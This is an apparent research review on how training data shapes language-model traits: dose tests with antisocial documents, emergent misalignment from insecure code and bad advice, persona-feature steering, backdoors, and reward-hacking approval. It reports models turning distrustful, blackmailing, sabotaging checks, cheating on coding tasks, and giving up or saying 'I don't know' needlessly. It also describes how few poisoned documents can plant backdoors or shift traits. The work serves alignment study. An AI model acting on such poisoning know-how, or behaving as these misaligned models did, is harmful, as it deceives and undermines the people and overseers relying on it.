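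The researchers repeated the test with a second antisocial set, rewritten to avoid describing how assistants behave. At 1%, endorsement was again 64.4%. But the amount of money sent to an unfamiliar person followed a different pattern:

| Antisocial set | Sent at 1% | Sent at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $4.38 | $3.51 |
| Rewritten | $5.41 | $4.88 |

At the 1% dose, two sets of models with the same level of belief sent amounts that differed by about a dollar. Kumar and colleagues caution that a model can learn the documents and endorse their claims without a matching change in its transfers, and they don't propose a minimum dose. The dose test also covered only stated beliefs and trust in an unfamiliar person. The fishery collapse and the suspicion of harmless requests come from models trained on the whole set. So there is good evidence that about 120 documents can change what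 a model says about people, but not that so few can make it treat people differently across many tasks.

The roughly 360 readings at the 1% dose total about 426,000 tokens, which is coincidentally almost exactly the length of the 250 gibberish documents in the backdoor experiments. But their share of the training data is about 6,000 times that of the gibberish documents in the largest backdoored model.

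The dose test can't show whether the number of documents or their share mattered. Because total training stayed the same, every tenfold increase in the share was also a tenfold increase in the number. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the two vary together.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the models at several points during training. This allows comparisons between models that had seen similar numbers of antisocial documents, but the models still differed in other ways. After 130 of its 1,299 steps, a model on the 10% mixture had trained on about as many antisocial documents, counting repeats, as a model on the 1% mixture did in its whole run. The first model had seen about 360 different documents once each, while the second had seen 120 documents three times each. The first was also still in the warm-up phase, when the learning rate is below its peak. Kumar and colleagues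 warn that the resulting curves don't establish a common threshold.

### More text with a narrower effect

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Korbak and colleagues used far more text and found a much narrower effect. They started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. Each set contained about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

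On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues found, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions the documents were based on.

This ranking mostly disappeared on seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in contexts drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and of sabotaging safety checks. The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of the seven. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. In tests of the models as agents, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three didn't differ significantly on average.

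So documents about badly behaved AI sometimes improved behaviour. OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which might then learn good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. Scores on every chat test except blackmail did improve as reinforcement learning continued, and reinforcement learning affected scores more than which documents the model was trained on.

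Korbak and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tried only one kind of document, fictional scenarios. They think 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the same text might have a more lasting effect earlier in training. Safety training could strengthen the effect or interfere with it. They also didn't check whether the documents made models better at recognising tests, which could make a model look better behaved than it is.

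Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that a little text easily sets broad traits. Its models were trained on about 800 times as many tokens on the chosen theme as the models in the 1% mixture. But the two groups tested their models at different stages. Kumar and colleagues measured beliefs and trust right after fine-tuning, and gave their models only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, to correct answer format, before the fishery. OpenAI tested its models after much more training on other things.

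The kind of later training matters too. Baines and colleagues repeated their charter experiment on another model with two training methods. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 34 points more often than a control model when the charter conflicted with profit. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. In a version that reasoned first, the model sometimes quoted the charter but then chose profit.

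*Shallow Beliefs* reports an even larger mismatch. After training on documents meant to make them approve of reward hacking, its models said they approved and defended that view when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat through reinforcement learning, they were more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 versus 0.25 to 0.36. An endorsement rate of 64.4% is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave after more training.

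### A few hundred replies

Researchers have produced fairly broad effects with much less text by training on examples of how a speaker responds. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) based their experiment on a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the theory, a single belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, what they remember and how they explain what happened.

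Researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned from 343 replies that expressed one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The replies almost never named the belief. Afterwards, the models chose among six responses to other kinds of question, such as why something had happened or what the speaker would do next. The share of chosen responses that expressed the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model.

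Some behaviour changed as well. Wu and colleagues asked five sets of models factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose that option, although only four of its 343 training replies contained the phrase. It was also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong.

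The 343 training examples contained little text, at most 176,000 tokens, because none was longer than 512 tokens, although the models went through them up to eight times. The effect also depended on the form of the text. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the increase was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The number of sentences was the same each time, so the number alone doesn't determine the effect.

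But the shift in choices shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the model no longer played the role from its training. The models also didn't become generally harmful. They gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of a standard set of open questions.

Fine-tuning on one subject can similarly shift a model's political opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, all in dry academic prose. They then scored the resulting models' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning answers moved the scores 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning ones moved them 0.168 to the left. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy, which stressed structural causes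 and the affected employee's perspective, moved the scores 0.152 to the left.

Part of this effect may come from word associations. Models trained on right-leaning economics also chose options such as turning right, stirring clockwise or going to starboard 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model. The political effect was much smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

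Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects without giving it a coherent trait. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both models' political answers shifted well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and without a clear liberal or conservative direction.

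*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares training on conversations with training on documents. Training on liberal or conservative conversations changed models' answers less the further a question was from the training topics, but it still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks.

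This may explain why a few hundred replies can do more than a large set of documents. It isn't a general rule, because Kumar and colleagues' documents affected behaviour in a fishery that the documents never mentioned. The difference may be that a belief about people's motives is relevant to more tasks than a belief about factory farming.

| Experiment | Different training text | Share of the run | Where the effect appeared |
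| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues, full set | 12,358 documents, 14.5 million tokens | 100% | Beliefs, trust, judgements of requests, cooperation |
| Kumar and colleagues, small dose | about 120 documents, 0.14 million tokens | 1% | Stated beliefs about AI users |
| OpenAI | 230,000 documents, 340 million tokens | 100% | Questions close to the documents |
| Wu and colleagues | 343 replies, at most 0.18 million tokens | 100% | Beliefs about the self, saying "I don't know", giving up |
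| Graham and colleagues | 50 to 200 answers | 100% | Political answers on unrelated subjects |

Across these experiments, the breadth of the effect doesn't increase with the amount of text. That is a problem for any theory based only on the quantity of text, whether measured as a count or as a share. But in every row except the small dose, the model trained only on the examples being tested, so these results aren't evidence that a few hundred examples would have a broad effect in an ordinary corpus.

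### Separating count from share

Graham and colleagues came close to separating the effect of the number of examples from that of their share of the training data. To test whether ordinary data would weaken the political shift, they mixed their economics examples with an equal amount of general assistant data. They apparently kept all 200 economics examples, which halved their share without changing their number.

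The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, as proportional exposure would predict, and the shift stayed significant in all ten subject areas. The right-leaning model lost more of its shift, which stayed significant in only two areas. In the backdoor experiments, 100 times as many harmless examples made little difference. This is some of the best evidence that broad traits are more sensitive to dilution than backdoors are, but it comes from a single twofold change. General assistant answers may also pull a model directly back towards its usual opinions, in which case the kind of text added mattered as well as the amount.

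Wu and colleagues varied the kind of text. They replaced 20% to 80% of the replies that expressed one negative belief, either with neutral replies or with replies that expressed the other two negative beliefs. The total number of replies stayed the same, so the number and share of original replies again fell together, but at each level both were the same for the two kinds of replacement. The models' preference for the original belief over the other two fell by 6.2 points more when the replacements expressed those other beliefs than when they were neutral. The intermediate view predicts this, since replies expressing the other beliefs bear on the same prompts. However, the measure subtracts any shift towards the other beliefs, so training on them lowers the score even if the original belief doesn't change.

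The missing experiment would vary the number of documents and the size of the corpus independently. Kumar and colleagues' antisocial documents would suit it well because the full set has large effects. The table shows the share of tokens they would make up in each of nine runs.

| Antisocial documents | 14 million tokens in total | 140 million | 1.4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
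| 1,200 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

The existing dose test covers only the column for 14 million tokens. If the number of antisocial documents determines the effect, results should stay the same across each row. If their share of the training data determines it, the three runs at 1% should match, even though one contains 100 times as many antisocial documents as another.

The truth may well lie in between, and the results could show where. Let N* be the number of documents needed for a certain effect, such as attributing bad intent to 40% of harmless requests, and let D be the total number of tokens. Then researchers could fit

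N* ∝ D^β

The number of documents needed to shift a trait may scale with corpus size raised to the power β. This number is fixed if β is 0 and grows in proportion to the corpus if β is 1, as it would if the effect depended on the documents' share of the corpus. If β is 0.5, a corpus ten times as large would need about 3.2 times as many documents. Repeating the experiment with backdoor documents in the same model would show whether β is higher for traits than for backdoors.

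Researchers would need to choose the other text as carefully as the dose. One series of runs could use ordinary web text, which is full of accounts of how people treat one another, and another could use text about subjects such as geology and programming. If the intermediate view is right, β should be clearly higher in the series with more text about people.

Longer runs also involve more training steps, which can change a model whatever the documents contain. Each corpus size would therefore need a control run without antisocial documents, and all runs would need the same learning rate schedule and number of passes. The 12,000 documents are also more varied than the 120, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety helps a model apply a belief indirectly. Some runs should therefore repeat the 120 documents 100 times each, to show how much of any difference comes from variety.

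The choice of documents could matter too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the most influential ones differ between models. With only 120 documents, researchers could mistake the effect of an unusually influential selection for an effect of the dose, so they would have to repeat each run with several random selections.

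Traits may not change smoothly with the dose either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) varied the proportion of harmful examples in fine-tuning data. On some questions misalignment was highest at intermediate proportions, and on others it appeared suddenly above a threshold, although the average rose more regularly. Averages could hide such differences, so the results for individual questions matter too.

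Researchers should mainly measure suspicion of harmless requests and behaviour in the fishery, where the full set had large effects, rather than money sent to strangers. They should take these measurements before and after the same post-training, including reinforcement learning, in case the effect is as short-lived as in OpenAI's study.

The basic experiment would take only about 14 billion tokens of training, with one pass through each corpus and three runs for each combination. That is less than 3% of what Tice and colleagues used for a single model, though the model here would be nearly five times as large. Scattering the documents through pretraining would take far more compute, but only that version would show whether a fixed number of them can shift a broad trait while the model is still learning how people behave from billions of other documents.

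## Whether a few documents create traits or select existing ones

The models that learned to distrust users, or to give up sooner, had already been trained on a vast amount of writing by and about distrustful and discouraged people. Defenders of the diffuse account can therefore reply that the models acquired their personas from many documents during pretraining, and that a few hundred later examples only selected one persona.

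This reply depends on the difference between creating a trait and selecting one. Training selects a trait if the model could already portray a character who has it and the new examples only make the assistant more like that character, and it creates a trait if the model could not portray such a character before.

The Bayesian version of the persona selection model makes the difference sharp. Suppose a malicious character starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 against an honest one, and each new example is 1.1 times as likely to come from the malicious character. After n examples the odds are

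odds after = (1/10,000) × 1.1ⁿ

which reaches even odds at about 97 examples. If the starting odds are zero, no number of examples is enough. Enlarging the pretraining corpus without changing its mix of characters leaves the starting odds alone, so 97 examples would still do. If selection is what happens, a small, fixed number of fine-tuning examples could therefore shift a broad trait even though the trait itself came from millions of documents.

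### Insecure code and the character who writes it

The standard test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The frequency of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

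Marks and colleagues explain the result by the kind of person who would write such code. A programmer who slips security holes into a customer's software without being asked is more likely than most to be malicious, and malicious people also give harmful advice about other things. Training on the code makes the assistant more like that programmer, including in ways the examples never show. The explanation also fits a control experiment in which the user asks for insecure code, for instance to teach a security course. Writing the code then shows only a willingness to follow instructions, and the broad misalignment largely disappears.

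### Turning up a single feature

If fine-tuning selects a persona, researchers should be able to find that persona in a model that has never trained on bad examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for it in four open models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another copy on good answers from the same field. They asked the copies eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and another model judged the answers. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the others almost never did.

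To compare the copies, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each one's internal activity into features. A feature might be active when the text is sarcastic, for example, or when one person is trying to manipulate another. For each feature, they subtracted its average activity in the well-trained copy from its average in the badly trained one. Because both copies had trained on the same subject, this removed most of the changes caused by the subject itself, such as law or medicine.

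Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misconduct. But in all four models, harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to talk an assistant out of its rules, and weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant.

Such a change could be a by-product of misalignment instead of its cause, so Vetter and colleagues also intervened directly, with a method called steering. At one layer of the network, they added a feature's direction to the model's activity while it wrote:

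h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activity, a long list of numbers; d is the feature's direction; and α sets how strongly to amplify it. No training takes place. In the copies trained on good answers, they amplified 126 features whose descriptions suggested misconduct, and 25 of these caused misalignment. The table shows the strongest feature in each model, at a strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

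| Model | Misaligned after harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned with one feature amplified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4% to 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% to 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% to 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% to 26.7% | 16.3% |

Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, even though they came from those that fine-tuning had changed most. Steering also worked in reverse, since weakening one feature in the misaligned Gemma 2 models reduced misalignment to about 1%.

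This is good evidence that the models could already produce the misconduct before training on any bad advice. It is weaker evidence that nothing new forms during fine-tuning, because the method can only detect changes in features that the autoencoder already contains. It also doesn't prove that the features come from pretraining, since all four models had been through post-training. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, responds to attempts to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil", and safety training may well include such attempts so that the model learns to refuse them.

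### From features back to web pages

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the kind of text that might have produced the features. The four models' original training data is secret, so they used a million web documents from the Olmo 3 corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and political opinion pieces. For the sarcasm features, the top documents shared a mocking tone, and their subject hardly mattered.

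A page can activate a feature that the model didn't learn from such pages, just as a person can recognise sarcasm in an article without having learned sarcasm from it. We also can't infer from the ranking how many documents it takes to create a persona, because the researchers chose to examine the top 1,000 for each feature.

They could, however, test whether this text causes misalignment. Training a model on the top 1,000 documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. For three of the features, the researchers also turned documents into question-and-answer pairs. In one version, a language model removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. As a control, the researchers made pairs from random documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after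 training on 1,000 pairs, all at the same learning rate.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved documents in their authors' words | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on retrieved documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written text didn't reliably cause misalignment, and even the low figures in the first row overstate its effect, because 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's were incoherent. The synthetic pairs were more effective at causing misalignment and produced far less incoherence. They also worked in a model other than the one whose feature was used to select the documents. Pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect, so the dark content evidently added to the effect of the format.

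Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the role of assistant rather than installing a new one. An answer in a tyrant's voice, placed where the assistant normally speaks, connects the assistant with tyrants, while a story about a tyrant makes no such connection and adds little to what the model has already learned about them. This would also help explain why Wu and colleagues had more success with a model's own replies than with another person's thoughts.

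But the retrieved documents differed from the synthetic pairs in both format and authorship, and either difference could explain the result. Vetter and colleagues knew of no case in which human-written fine-tuning data had caused emergent misalignment, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports one. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, pairing each question with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Human-written text can therefore cause misalignment when it already consists of answers, which suggests that the difference in format explains the earlier result.

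The popular answers are a problem for the selection account, though, because a good chemistry answer is hardly evidence of a malicious author. Perhaps any new training of this kind undoes some of a model's safety training, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues discuss, and the bad answers also change its persona.

### How early trait directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the best evidence that such traits begin in pretraining. They examined 17 copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. To find a direction for "evil", they had each copy continue texts about a character called Alex, who intends harm in some versions and is harmless in others. They averaged the network's activity over each kind of continuation and subtracted one average from the other. They then steered with this direction, much as Vetter and colleagues did with features.

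Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. At the average document length in the Olmo 3 mix, that is about 8.5 million documents. The directions may have formed earlier, since the method only works on a model that can write coherent text. Directions from these early checkpoints also steered the fully post-trained assistant, so post-training had not replaced them with unrelated ones.

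However, the directions kept changing. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This similarity rose steadily as pretraining continued. Traits also developed at different times. The effect of the evil direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end. Most of these findings held for a second model, Apertus-8B, but its early evil directions hardly affected the post-trained assistant.

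These results support the diffuse account but don't prove it. A rough version of the trait emerged from eight million documents, and nobody had planted a special set among them to teach evil. But the remaining 99.8% of the corpus wasn't necessary for that rough version to exist. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also leave open which data drive the process, so we don't know how many of the eight million documents mattered, and a few thousand crime stories might have been enough.

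A trait direction also differs from a disposition. A model needs trait directions to write a convincing villain, but it may still be honest as an assistant. The early directions show when the model becomes able to portray a trait, but they don't measure how likely it is to display that trait when no one asks for it.

### Which examples do the selecting

Even if pretraining supplies the persona, that doesn't explain why a particular fine-tuning set brings it out. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a trait to individual fine-tuning examples. Ordinary influence functions start from a single output and tend to pick out examples that share its wording. For an answer about violent revenge that happened to mention legal and privacy matters, they returned examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

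Kowal and colleagues replaced the output with a trait direction and asked which examples would increase the model's activity along it. The same answer now led to examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. Their simplest approximation needs no gradients at all:

score(z) = v · a(z)

where v is the trait direction and a(z) is the model's average activity while it reads example z. It was about 20 times faster than the full method, but sometimes failed when the training examples had little to do with the trait on the surface, as with faulty solutions to mathematics problems.

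The researchers tested the rankings by retraining. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was bad in some way. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest scores could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. Some of that increase is expected, because choosing the top of a good ranking leaves out the harmless half.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* avoids this problem because all of its roughly 5,900 examples per subject are bad advice. Training on a random 5% of them, about 295 examples, caused at least as much misalignment as training on the full set. One pass over 1%, about 59 examples, had little effect. But when the researchers repeated the most influential 1% until the model had taken as many training steps as with the full set, most of the misalignment returned. The least influential 1%, repeated equally often, had hardly any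 effect.

So a few hundred examples, close to the number of documents in the backdoor experiments, can change an assistant's behaviour across unrelated questions. The similar numbers prove little, because the bad advice made up all of the fine-tuning data. But the reply has a limit, because if 295 examples can determine which of a model's many personas users meet, the accumulated text of pretraining explains the range of personas much better than it explains which one appears. Both attribution studies traced only fine-tuning data, so they can't show which documents produced that range.

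### Whether a persona is really at work

Nadaf tested the selection account most directly. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he gave a model the same response twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. He did this for four unrelated subjects. The sets of directions from these subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. When he removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

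This is hard to explain unless something like a reckless character existed beforehand. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have stayed well behaved only because it never learned the bad examples. All the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training, so Nadaf leaves the origin of the directions open.

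One of his results goes against the usual explanation that the model infers a malicious programmer from insecure code. If that were so, presenting the code as teaching material should have reduced misaligned answers. In his own fine-tuning runs, the code produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time when presented as teaching material, and 1.8% to 5.2% of the time when it wasn't.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that fine-tuning selects a general evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's internal activity. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A general evil persona should be harmful regardless of distance, and when the researchers instructed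 models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero.

That average covers four models, and the correlation for the instructed persona ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across them. In the Olmo model, it was about as negative as after fine-tuning. A defender could also say that training selects a narrower character, such as a bad adviser, who behaves worst when someone wants advice. This fits another of their findings, that rewriting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

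The persona selection model fits less well with an experiment by Li and colleagues. They took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. If both had adopted the same persona, this should have reduced misalignment, but misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. The persona selection model can accommodate this result by assuming two different bad characters, but it didn't predict it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the selected persona will be.

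Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes distinguishing this damage from the selection of existing traits by adding a second training objective that preserves the original model's questionnaire answers in different roles. If the assistant still becomes harmful while the other personas remain distinct, damage can't be the whole explanation.

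Emergent misalignment is also not universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases. All four of Vetter and colleagues' much smaller models became misaligned, which suggests that the choice of training data and criteria matters a great deal. If every assistant contains a harmful persona that a little bad text can bring out, it evidently emerges far more easily in some experiments than in others.

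### What would count as creation

Selection can't explain the gibberish backdoor. No character in ordinary text responds to one particular meaningless phrase with a stream of random tokens, so the 250 documents created that connection. The backdoor that switches to German is a mixed case, because the model already knew German and only the connection to the trigger was new. The hidden objective of pleasing reward models is also a mixed case, because the reward models' invented flaws were new to the model, but it had surely read about people who tell their judges what they want to hear.

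These cases suggest why a small set of examples might be enough to give a model a broad trait. If pretraining has already built both a reckless character and an assistant, fine-tuning only has to connect them, and a few hundred documents can evidently do that. Building the character itself from so little text would be much harder. This argument is plausible, but it could become an excuse, because people have written about nearly every human trait, and so a defender of the argument can claim after any experiment that the persona already existed.

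Researchers could test whether a few documents select an existing persona by looking for that persona before fine-tuning. They could train a model on text that lacks a trait, check that no direction in its activations steers it toward that trait, and then fine-tune it on a few hundred narrow examples. If the model then showed the trait across unrelated prompts as readily as a model with ordinary pretraining and the same fine-tuning, the examples would have created the trait. If only the ordinary model showed it, the examples would have selected something pretraining had already produced. If the filtered model needed 50 times as many examples to show the trait, that factor would be a measure of how much pretraining had contributed.

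Tice and colleagues have come closest to this. All four of their models became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one whose pretraining text had been filtered to remove discussion of AI. Stories about dangerous machines are therefore not necessary for broad misalignment. But the filter left in text about human villains such as swindlers and tyrants, so a harmful persona was still available for fine-tuning to select.

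Removing the pages that involve deception as well would be extremely difficult. If a corpus has ten million of them, a filter that catches 99.9% leaves 10,000, which is 40 times the number of documents in the backdoor experiments. Writing a corpus from scratch in which nobody deceives anyone would be safer, but the models would be small and the stories simple. It might then be hard to tell whether a model failed to become deceptive because it had no persona to select or because it couldn't generalise much.

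The saved copies of Olmo 3 allow a test that takes less compute, because humour develops much later than evil. Researchers could take a copy from early in pretraining, when it has a usable direction for evil but none for humour, and fine-tune it on a few hundred replies about car repair, either malicious or funny, to see which trait spreads to other subjects. If fine-tuning selects existing traits, only malice should spread in the early copy, but humour should spread too in a later copy that has a direction for it. Comparing two traits in the same copy would also control for the poor writing of early models, although humour may simply be harder to learn.
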